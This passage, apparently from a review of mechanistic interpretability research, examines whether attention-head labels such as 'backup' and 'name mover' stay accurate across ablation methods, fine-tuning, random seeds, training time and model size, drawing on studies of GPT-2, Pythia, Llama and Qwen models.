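The ranking is less precise at the top than 0.941 may suggest, as its top eight heads include only four of the eight known backups. Some of the other four heads in the top eight may be compensating heads that the original list missed. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their intact outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight known backups instead. However, the score only weakly predicts how much any single head repairs. Its rank correlation with repair, measured by freezing one head at a time on new prompts, was 0.20 for the removal of name movers and averaged 0.12 over four kinds of removed heads.

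Real backup heads are somewhat active even in the intact model, so they can be detected there. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers identified backup heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the correct name gave 0.96. Neither measure is among the three that the proof covers. The proof shows that ablation and gradients can miss a backup head in the intact model, but an analysis of attention may still find it.

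### Heads that respond in proportion

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating components already respond to the upstream signal in the intact model, and that ablation only reveals this. The word "dormant" suggests instead that a backup head switches on when the name movers fail. An ordinary ablation measures only two states, with and without the signal, so its result would look the same whether a component switched on suddenly or had been responding gradually all along.

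To tell these two possibilities apart, the researchers changed the signal in steps. They used pairs of prompts with opposite answers, *x* and *x′*, and recorded an upstream component's activation on each. With *m* as the midpoint of the two activations and Δ as $a(x') - a(x)$, they set the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

The parameter λ is called the dose. At λ = 1 the activation is unchanged, at λ = 0 it no longer indicates which answer is right, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the other prompt. Setting the activation to a fixed value *v*, as many ablations do, gives a dose of $2(m-v)/\Delta$. The dose therefore varies between prompt pairs, and researchers who use ordinary ablations do not control it.

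At each dose, they measured how much a later component *r* contributed to the right answer. They replaced its activation with the one from the partner prompt and recorded how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, meaning that its contribution to the right answer rises as the upstream signal weakens. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has an intercept of about −1.79 and a slope of −1.16, so it contributes −2.95 in the intact model and −1.79 when the upstream signal is neutral. This increase of 1.16 would count as repair in an ablation study, although the contribution is still negative and the neuron responds to its input in the same way as before.

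Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements are true. Of the 81 neurons and other small components that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers had chosen components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common counterweights are.

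They then varied the outputs of two name mover heads, L9H6 and L9H9, in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. Ten of the heads they examined are in later layers, so the change could affect them.

| Head | Label | Slope | Follows the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | yes |
| L11H2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | yes |
| L10H2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | yes |
| L11H6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 | yes |
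| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | yes |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | no, curved |
| L11H9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | yes |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | yes |
| L10H6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | no, nearly flat |
| L10H1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | no, nearly flat |

Wang and colleagues did not list L11H6 among their eight backups. All seven heads that follow the line are counterweights, including L10H0, which is also a name mover. The curve for L11H10 straightened when the researchers controlled L10H7 along with the two name movers, which suggests that L11H10 responds to the name movers largely through L10H7.

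The straight line is an approximation. At doses the researchers had left out of the fit, interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the results better than the line did, and the line fails beyond λ = −1. Mean ablation of L9H6 falls outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs, so the law does not cover every ordinary ablation. Whether the three exceptions fail also depends on the reference convention. All ten heads passed under the convention that the researchers used for the true–false task.

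Evidence from ordinary text makes constant opposition more plausible in general. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer's output tends to point partly against the output of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 without any ablation. When they scaled the earlier layer's output up or down, the opposition changed almost in proportion. But they studied whole layers, and GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so the result is not direct evidence about the IOI heads.

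### Whether the two accounts conflict

A dormant backup can also be a counterweight. In the simple case that Gong and colleagues used for their proof, the backup head contributes $(1-q)w$, which is zero in the intact model and grows linearly as *q* falls. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, the intercept and slope cancel at λ = 1. A head needs only a negative slope to count as a counterweight, so it may contribute nothing in the intact model, or even help a little.

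An experiment by Gong and colleagues also suggests that backup heads respond gradually rather than switching on. They weakened the name movers by a quarter at a time and measured how much ablating a backup head reduced the logit difference. The average reduction rose in almost equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These are averages, so individual heads could still behave differently.

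The results for L10H6 are harder to reconcile. Its direct effect tripled when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, but Ahmad and colleagues found a slope they could not distinguish from zero. One possible reason is that the experiments removed different things. Zero ablation deletes a name mover's entire output, while the dose changes only the part that depends on which name is right. The unchanged part could still signal that some name has been copied, and L10H6 may respond to that signal. This would fit McDougall and colleagues' finding that most backup heads respond little to the component that raises the right name. The measurements also differ, because a direct effect leaves out a head's influence through later heads and can grow through rescaling alone. Separately varying the part of the name movers' output that does not depend on which name is right would help settle the question.

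### Dividing the repair among its sources

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used an accounting identity to separate the damage to a group of heads from the response of the rest of the model. They ablated heads that copy the right name on IOI prompts, which they call retrieval heads. The identity is

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

- *H*, the harm, is the fall in the logit difference.
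- *D*, the deficit, is the direct effect that the damaged heads lose.
- *R*, the released suppression, is the amount by which copy-suppression heads lower the right name less than before.
- *B*, the backup response, is the net change in the direct effects of all other heads and MLP layers.
- *N* is the change due to the final normalisation.

When the researchers ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, released suppression supplied 0.32 and the backup response 0.51. Total repair was 0.97, which leaves 0.14 for normalisation. The harm was therefore

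$$H = D - 0.32 - 0.51 - 0.14 = D - 0.97$$

Released suppression could not have contributed much more, because the copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.41 in the intact model. With twenty or more heads ablated, the backup response was at least twice as large as the effect of released suppression.

The identity always balances, because *N* includes whatever the other terms don't account for. It shows where the output changed but not why. The backup response includes name-copying heads that the researchers had not ablated, so it combines heads that were already copying names with heads that copied them more after the ablation.

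### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues used the identity to compare six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. The contribution of the ten strongest heads varies between models, so the researchers compared the models at an equal deficit of 0.5 logits. Pythia-410M repaired all of it and ended about 0.05 above its original logit difference. In Pythia-12B, about 0.38 of the 0.5 was not repaired.

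They repeated the comparison on 2,000 new prompts with a deficit of about 0.8.

| Model | Deficit *D* | Released suppression *R* | Backup response *B* | Normalisation *N* | Harm *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
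| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Repair was complete in the three smaller models but not in the three larger ones, with a sharp change between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. It came mostly from released suppression in the smallest model and almost entirely from the backup response in the next two. These results cover one task and one training run per size, so they are good evidence that repair differs between these models but weaker evidence for a general law of scale.

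The larger models still have heads that compensate. In Pythia-12B, the net response of the attention heads was only 0.07. But when Gupta and colleagues held the 34 heads with the clearest helpful responses at their outputs from the intact model, the harm rose by 0.30. They suggest that helpful and harmful responses may partly cancel in the larger models, but they have not tested this.

Backup heads may not respond directly to the removal of other heads. In one experiment, the name-copying heads' output was removed from the input of selected backup heads but left in place for the rest of the model. The backup heads showed almost none of the response they showed after a full ablation, which suggests that their response depends on changes elsewhere in the model. Copy-suppression heads did suppress less when the same output was removed from their input.

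Compensation also occurs when heads are damaged but still active. In Pythia-410M, rounding the weights of ten name-copying heads to 4-bit numbers, with deliberately poor settings, reduced the heads' direct effect by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

### What the label "backup" describes

The backup heads L9H0 and L9H7 cannot respond to the removal of the name movers. They run in parallel with L9H6 and L9H9, and the third name mover, L10H0, is one layer later, so removing the name movers does not change the inputs or outputs of L9H0 and L9H7. They were labelled "backup" because their direct effect was large enough after the ablation, and any growth in that effect must come from the final rescaling.

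The heads that respond to ablation can also copy names without it. Rushing and Nanda observed backup name movers moving names on general text. On IOI prompts, the backup heads also began to move names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which lacks the name movers' output. L10H0 also blurs the boundary between the two labels, because it is a name mover whose contribution grows when the other two name movers weaken.

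"Backup" therefore describes the state of a network with certain heads missing on certain prompts better than it describes a head's job. The head's own properties are what it copies and how its attention depends on earlier outputs. L10H10, for example, could be described as a head that copies names on IOI prompts and contributes more when L9H6 and L9H9 write less. A claim that it is a backup should also name the heads removed and the kind of ablation, since it may respond differently to another combination.

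## Labels before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so even a label based on a head's weights may no longer be accurate afterward. Studies that compare one model before and after further training suggest that broad roles usually persist if the new training reinforces what the heads already do, or at least does not work against it. The evidence is weaker for individual heads and often ambiguous for heads that seem to be new.

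### Tracking objects in boxes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it: Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on user conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both fine-tuned on arithmetic problems. Fine-tuning updated all the weights in FLoat-7B, while Goat-7B used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices to add to them.

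The test prompts state which object is in each of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q …") and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B completed 66% of them correctly. The two models fine-tuned only on arithmetic reached 82%.

The researchers found the circuit in Llama-7B by path patching backwards from the output. They first kept 90 heads, then dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72 heads in four groups.

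| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | earlier mention of the box in question | attend to tokens in the same part of the text |
| Position detectors | 20 | box label in the question | detect the position of the right object |
| Position transmitters | 7 | last token | pass the position to the value fetchers' queries |
| Value fetchers | 40 | last token | attend to the object and copy it |

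The labels come from patching between prompts. For example, when the researchers patched in position heads from a prompt whose right answer was the third object, the model tended to name the third object in the new prompt. This test revealed no function for the structure readers, so their label describes only an attention pattern.

Prakash and colleagues then ran the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, with the other heads mean-ablated.

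| Model | Full model | Llama-7B circuit alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. The patching tests also showed that each group had the same function in all four models, so the evidence covers what the groups do as well as which heads belong to them.

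A new search in each arithmetic model found a circuit of 175 heads, and Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had added components. However, they started these searches with 200 heads instead of 90. When they ran Goat-7B's 175-head circuit in Llama-7B, accuracy rose to 77%, higher than the intact model's. So at least some of the additional heads could already help with the task before fine-tuning.

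The lists of individual heads agree less well than the groups. Of the 40 value fetchers in Llama-7B, 27 have the same label in Goat-7B, compared with about three expected by chance. Eight are missing from the Goat-7B circuit, and the other five (L14H13, L15H13, L15H18, L18H3 and L18H28) are position transmitters there. In FLoat-7B, which was trained on the same data, four of those five are value fetchers and only L15H13 is a position transmitter. No head is on both lists within one model, so a head that does some of both jobs could switch lists after a small change in its effects.

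Goat-7B and FLoat-7B share only 40 of their 68 value fetchers, yet each model's circuit recovers at least 93% of the other's accuracy. The fact that a head is labeled a value fetcher in only one of the two models is therefore weak evidence that its role changed.

To locate the source of the improvement, the researchers gave Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model the same prompt, then copied the outputs of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B (activation patching). The value fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, and the position transmitters' outputs also produced a substantial gain. Since Llama-7B's later layers could use these outputs, their form must still be compatible after fine-tuning. But earlier heads affect where a value fetcher attends, and therefore what it outputs, so the patch does not show that the value fetchers' own weights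 improved. The gain from the position transmitters suggests that part of the improvement arises before the value fetchers.

### More training on the IOI task

Training directly on a task might change its circuit more. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on 6,360 IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data). After each period of training, they searched for the circuit again and compared it with the original circuit, which they ran inside the fine-tuned model. The table shows average logit differences.

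| Epochs | Full model | New circuit | Gap between new and original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

The logit difference started at about 3.55, and GPT-2 Small already gave the right name a higher logit on nearly every sentence, so the training mostly widened the gap. Chhabra and colleagues attribute the increase partly to new components that copy the old mechanisms. According to their figures, these components account for a modest part of the increase at three epochs and almost none at 100, when the original circuit accounts for about 98% of the new circuit's logit difference.

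Fine-tuning strengthened the existing heads. The name mover L9H9 attended less to the repeated name and wrote the right name more strongly. Copying attention patterns from the fine-tuned model into the original raised the logit difference, so part of the change was in where the heads attend. The negative name movers also became stronger, although they lower the right name's logit. Copy suppression could explain this, because a more confident prediction of the right name gives these heads more to suppress.

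Chhabra and colleagues reclassified one head, L10H10, from backup name mover to name mover after its direct effect rose from 0.4 to 1.8 over three epochs of fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it already attended and copied much as name movers do, so the new label reflects a larger contribution more than a change in function.

The researchers also examined versions of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned on other data. The logit difference was 5.39 after training on instructions, 4.5 after training on mathematical text and 3.46 after training on Wikipedia articles. In new searches, they found circuits of similar size that recovered at least 96.8% of each model's performance. The IOI circuit thus seems to persist through unrelated training, but such training does not always strengthen it, as the Wikipedia version shows.

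### Training against the task

Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Small on sentences with wrong answers. In one set, a random name replaced the right one, so that Mark gave flowers to "Stephanie" in a sentence about Mark and Rebecca. After three epochs, the model still ranked "Mary" first in a sentence about John and Mary, with a logit of 21.70 to 21.40 for "Elizabeth". Checking accuracy on this sentence would therefore not have revealed that the name movers had stopped copying the right name. The researchers traced this change to the S-inhibition heads, which now steered the name movers away from both names.

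In another set, the answer was always the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06. L9H9 now raised the logit of the repeated name and lowered that of the originally correct name, while the negative name mover L11H10 lowered the logit of the repeated name. Ablating the S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect.

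This apparent reversal of roles may be mostly a change in attention. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues altered the S-inhibition heads' outputs in the original model, the name movers also copied the wrong name while doing the same calculation. L9H9 may still copy whatever it attends to. Copy suppression predicts the reversal in L11H10, which Chhabra and colleagues found surprising, because a head that suppresses copies should lower the logit of whichever name the model is about to repeat. A label such as "copies names" could therefore still fit when "copies the indirect object" no longer does. Repeating the OV test on the corrupted model would help settle this.

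A third set replaced the second mention of the subject with a new name but kept the right answer. Training on it produced no noticeable change in the circuit.

When the researchers retrained the first two corrupted models on correct sentences, the original mechanisms returned. The new circuits recovered 95% and 96% of the models' performance, and L9H9 again copied the right name, more strongly than before the corruption. The researchers call this recovery neuroplasticity and report the same pattern of strengthening, corruption and recovery on a task about spans of years. The corrupted training was brief and used a low learning rate, so the weights may have stayed close enough to their old values that the same heads were the easiest to restore. Longer corrupted training could have a more lasting effect.

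### Learning arithmetic with LoRA

The base model could already do the box and IOI tasks. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that the base model mostly could not do. They used LoRA to train Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of maths problem. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 500, accuracy rose from 9.9% to as much as 69.7%, depending on the size of the added matrices.

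They saved ten checkpoints during training and used an automatic search to find a circuit at each one, keeping the top 5% of connections. To compare checkpoints, they calculated an average rate of change:

$$\text{rate of change} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,N_0}$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of nodes (heads and MLP blocks) or connections in the initial circuit, *n* is the number of steps from one checkpoint to the next, and $c_k$ is the number of nodes or connections that enter or leave the circuit in step *k*. Suppose a circuit starts with 100 nodes and 2,000 connections, and an average of 5 nodes and 250 connections enter or leave at each step. The rates are then 5% for nodes and 12.5% for connections.

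On the three main tasks, connections changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Connections also changed more than nodes when the researchers updated all the weights, used two other efficient training methods, or trained models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning creates a new circuit mostly by reconnecting existing components.

Some of this gap arises because the search keeps a head in the circuit as long as it has one connection, so a head can lose most of its connections without counting as a changed node. Makou and colleagues found that connections also vary between repeated searches, but this noise alone would not explain why the changes became smaller as training progressed. When Wang, Hu and colleagues gave larger LoRA matrices to the layers whose connections changed most, accuracy on problems with numbers up to 500 reached 73.0%, compared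 with 64.2% when they chose the layers at random. The changes therefore seem to identify layers that matter for learning the task.

This study did not give the heads functional labels. A head that stays in the circuit but reads from different components could be performing the same function on new input or a different function.

### Changes in the later layers

Attention patterns provide some evidence that fine-tuning affects later layers most. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. They scored each head by its average attention to the tokens that a label predicts, such as neighbouring or grammatically related words, divided by its average attention to all tokens.

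After fine-tuning on four language tasks, these scores had barely changed in the first eight of BERT's 12 layers. In the last four, heads gave less attention to the marker that separates sentences and more to tokens in their own sentence. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar difference between layers in models that process images and text. Reinforcement learning increased attention from the models' reasoning to the image in middle and late layers, but left early layers largely unchanged.

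Both results are averages over many heads. Two heads in an early layer could swap roles without changing the average, so the results only weakly support keeping the label of any one early head.

### New heads in reasoning models

*Thinking Sparks!* makes the strongest claim that heads take on new roles after fine-tuning. It compares the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with versions trained to reason at length before answering, using supervised fine-tuning, distillation or GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate written solutions, and distillation trains it on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others.

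On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the base Qwen model's circuit had 56 heads. About two-thirds of these remained after distillation, and 32 new heads appeared. Supervised fine-tuning added 34 heads. About half of the additions appeared within the first 100 training steps, and most lasted to the end. GRPO added only 19 or 20, depending on the training problems. During GRPO, heads repeatedly entered and left the circuit, and the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward. In Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO added many more heads in the second part of training, so it does not always add as few as it did in Qwen.

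"New" here means absent from the circuit found in the base model. But the base model's prompts included the start of an ordinary solution, while the reasoning model's included the start of a long chain of reasoning. A head that responds to phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem" could therefore look like a product of training. In the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, a prompt without the marker that opens the reasoning gave a noticeably more complex circuit, although the weights were the same.

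The paper tests whether the new heads matter by setting small groups of them to zero in the distilled models. The table gives accuracy in percent. AMC is another maths competition, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | new heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
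| 1.5B | heads only in the base circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | new heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | heads only in the base circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

In the smaller model, removing the new heads lowered scores more than removing the old ones on AIME, but less on the other two tests. In the larger model, removing the new heads improved three of the four scores. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. These results give little support for a general label such as "reasoning head".

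Some of the heads that entered the circuit during supervised fine-tuning were probably important beforehand. Zeroing about ten of them cut accuracy from 13.3% to zero on AIME 2024 and from 56.0% to 0.1% on another maths test. The scores before ablation are the base model's, so it apparently already depended on these heads. If so, they were missing from its circuit because of the prompts or the search threshold.

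### Turning reasoning on and off

Qwen3-8B can answer with or without explicit reasoning. An empty, already closed reasoning block in the prompt turns reasoning off. *Thinking Sparks!* found no heads that were only in the circuit with reasoning on, but many that were only in the circuit with it off. The paper suggests that this wider set compensates for the missing reasoning. Ablating some of these heads raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 36.6% but lowered it on AMC from 67.4% to 61.4%. When allowed up to 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the intact model did slightly better than the ablated one. The weights are identical in both modes, so the difference between the two circuits comes from the prompt, not from training.

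*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests another explanation for at least some of these heads. It identifies a small set of heads in Qwen3 models that attend to the empty block and keep the model from reasoning at length. Such heads would be active only with reasoning off. If the ablation in *Thinking Sparks!* removed any of them, the gain on AIME could come from the model starting to reason again.

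Zhu and colleagues then trained the models using GRPO with reasoning off. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, compared with 74% for the original model with reasoning on. The change in the model's internal state passed through the same heads that read the empty block. The researchers also identified an eight-dimensional part of the activations that separates the two modes. Replacing its values in the trained model with those from the original model removed 75% of the gain.

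Zhu and colleagues next multiplied the weight changes from training by factors greater than one. Accuracy reached 72% but never exceeded the original model's accuracy with reasoning on. When they tripled the changes, 51% of responses contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, although the model had not opened one. They conclude that much of the gain comes from reactivating existing reasoning behaviour. A head that enters the circuit during such training may therefore be an old head that the prompt had kept inactive.

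*Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranked heads in Qwen3 models by importance, using the size of their gradients, which measure how strongly the training signal pushes on their weights. Heads that started in the top half generally stayed there during reinforcement learning on maths, coding and instruction following. This stability does not justify keeping a head's functional label, because a head can keep its rank while its role changes.

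### Why the results differ

The base model's ability explains part of the disagreement. Llama-7B could already track objects and GPT-2 Small could already do IOI, so fine-tuning could improve both models by strengthening existing heads. Pythia-1.4B could do little of the harder arithmetic, and its circuits changed more. But the studies also used different search methods, which may account for some of the difference.

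How long a model is trained seems to matter less than which answers it is trained to give. After 100 epochs on correct IOI sentences, the original circuit still accounted for nearly all of the model's performance on the task, but three epochs on wrong answers stopped the name movers from copying the right name. The strength of training could matter too, but these studies changed the data, learning rate and method together, so they do not isolate its effect.

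Much of the remaining difference between findings comes from the choice of measurement. L10H10 was in the IOI circuit before and after fine-tuning, but its direct effect more than quadrupled, so it counts as stable if a study measures membership and as changed if it measures causal effect. Lists of circuit members can also exaggerate change, since a small shift in score can move a head near the threshold into or out of the circuit.

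### Which labels to carry over

The case for keeping a label without rechecking is strongest when the label covers a group of heads, the base model already does the task, and the fine-tuning was on conversations or another subject. The position heads and value fetchers of Llama-7B meet these conditions in all three fine-tuned models, and both ablation and patching support their labels. The IOI groups in GPT-2 Small are a similar case after training on instructions, mathematical text or Wikipedia, although the evidence comes mainly from new circuit searches. It is reasonable to assume that the groups also persist in another model with similar training, but some heads on the original list may not.

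A label for what a head writes, such as "copies names", is probably more reliable after fine-tuning than one for where it attends, because the clearest changes in the IOI heads involved attention. This is an inference, but the OV test takes little enough compute to repeat on the new weights.

Other labels need to be tested again after fine-tuning. Whether a head is a "backup" depends on how much the other heads contribute, which fine-tuning changes. Any label that refers to the right answer may fail if training changes which answer is right. To test a supposed reasoning head, researchers should run the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and ablate the head in each, with random heads from the same layers as a control. If ablating the head also lowers the base model's performance more than ablating the random heads does, fine-tuning did not create the head's role.

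## Labels across training runs, training time and model size

Fine-tuning starts from finished weights, so a head such as L9H9 is still recognisably the same head afterwards. Heads in two models trained from scratch can't be matched by number, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping the weights of L9H9 and L9H2 in GPT-2 Small, for example, would not change what the model computes. If OpenAI had trained GPT-2 Small a second time, there would be no reason to expect the new L9H9 to be a name mover.

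A label can carry over from one model to another in a weak sense, if some head in the second model has the same role, or in a stronger sense, if a corresponding head has it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which heads in two models might correspond. They may meet the same functional definition, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, interact with the same kinds of components, or occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights. Of these, Trott considers only the first necessary for saying that two heads do the same thing. The other four affect how much a researcher can predict about one model from studying another.

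### The same training with a different random seed

A random seed determines a model's starting weights and often the order of its training data. Trott compared nine seeds for each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott measured each head's average attention from a token to the one before it, using sentences from ten English stories. Strong previous-token attention usually appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Across all 36 runs, a curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the highest average among a model's heads.

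The position of these heads was less predictable. In Pythia-14M, the strongest ones formed in either of two neighbouring layers, depending on the seed, and position varied even more across model sizes. Larger models developed previous-token attention slightly earlier and reached a higher peak. The higher peak may partly reflect the number of heads, since the best of 384 heads in Pythia-410M will tend to score higher than the best of 24 in Pythia-14M.

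*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the time at which induction heads formed varied little between three seeds in each of six training set-ups, and that a formula based on batch size and context length predicted it well.

The location of induction heads can change between training runs. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 127 million parameters and 144 heads three times, using the same random starting weights in the layers but different embeddings, tokenizers and data order. The three runs produced 12 induction heads in total, no two of them in the same place. This is about what chance would produce, because two random sets of four heads out of 144 share only 0.1 heads on average.

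The outcome changed when the three runs started from layers already trained on English, though each run still had new embeddings and a new tokenizer. Three heads were induction heads in all three runs, as they had been in the starting model, and only one other head became an induction head in any run. Further training tends to reuse a circuit that already exists, which helps explain why labels survive fine-tuning better than retraining.

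*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) shows how an induction circuit might form in one location rather than another. The circuit needs two heads in different layers, so a toy model with three layers of one head each has three possible circuits, while a model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504. In the toy model, the starting weights influenced which circuit formed, but not in a simple way, partly because circuits that share a head can help each other develop.

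### Matching heads by their attention patterns

Most heads are harder to recognise than previous-token and induction heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues therefore compared heads between runs without labelling them. They trained 26 designs of GPT-style model with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers. The designs also differed in heads per layer, training algorithm and whether they had MLP blocks. They trained each design 50 times, except for the two the size of GPT-2 Small, which they trained five times each.

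On any prompt, a head's attention weights form a table with one row and one column per token. To compare two heads, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity of their tables and averaged it over 100 prompts. For each head *i* in a chosen run *m*, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run, then averaged these best scores:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\,\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\left(A_i^{m}(p),\,A_j^{n}(p)\right)$$

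Here $A_i^{m}(p)$ is the head's attention table on prompt *p*, *P* is the set of prompts, *N* is the number of runs, and *j* covers the heads in the same layer of run *n*. If a head's best match scores 0.9 in one run and 0.7 in another, its stability is 0.8. The numbering of the heads doesn't affect the score, because the match can be any head in the layer.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again in the last layers. In the 8- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was usually near the middle. Deeper models tended to have a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, so heads that moved to another layer do not explain most of the dip.

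A score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of heads have a counterpart. Attention weights are never negative, so two heads that both attend mainly to the first token will score high even if they have nothing else in common. Several heads can also share the same best match. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers resemble their neighbours less than heads in the early and late layers do, which makes good matches harder to find for the middle heads. The dip may therefore partly reflect how distinctive those heads are.

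Stability also fell sharply as the researchers lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 words. Some of this decline comes from the measure itself, because the first token can attend only to itself. The first row of the table is therefore identical for every head, and it counts for more in a short prompt. But heads can also differ more on longer prompts, and language models usually process texts much longer than 50 words.

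The training algorithm had a large effect on stability. AdamW differs from the older Adam in how it applies weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step to keep them small. Switching from Adam to AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and in all the models without MLP blocks. It had little effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly the models predict text. Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 designs with more than two layers, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96.

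To test whether models rely on unstable heads, the researchers set each head's output to zero and measured the rise in perplexity. Within a layer, removing less stable heads tended to raise perplexity more, and this tendency was stronger in deeper layers. The correlations were small and noisy, so they suggest only that some unstable heads matter to the model.

The residual stream varied less between runs than the heads did. Different sets of heads may therefore add up to similar vectors, as one would expect if several heads share a function. But the researchers used a different similarity measure for the residual stream than for the heads, so the size of the gap in variation is hard to interpret.

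The largest model in the study had 124 million parameters. The score compares only attention patterns, so two heads could get a high score by attending to the same tokens even if their outputs differ. Two name movers from different runs could also copy names in the same way but get a low score because they attend differently on prompts without names. The results are good evidence that a researcher often cannot find a close counterpart for a middle-layer head in a second run of a small model, but they do not establish how often a role is missing from the second run.

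### Heads that change roles during training

Even within a single run, a label may be accurate at one point in training but not at another. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for the circuits behind four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. The tasks were IOI, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a span of years with a later year.

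The researchers scored the heads in these circuits for four known roles. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and successor heads at about the same time. Name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Copy-suppression heads developed over a similar period, but how quickly and strongly they developed varied more between models. The models learned the related tasks at around the time these heads appeared. But all Pythia models train on the same data, so the shared timing might not extend to models trained on different text.

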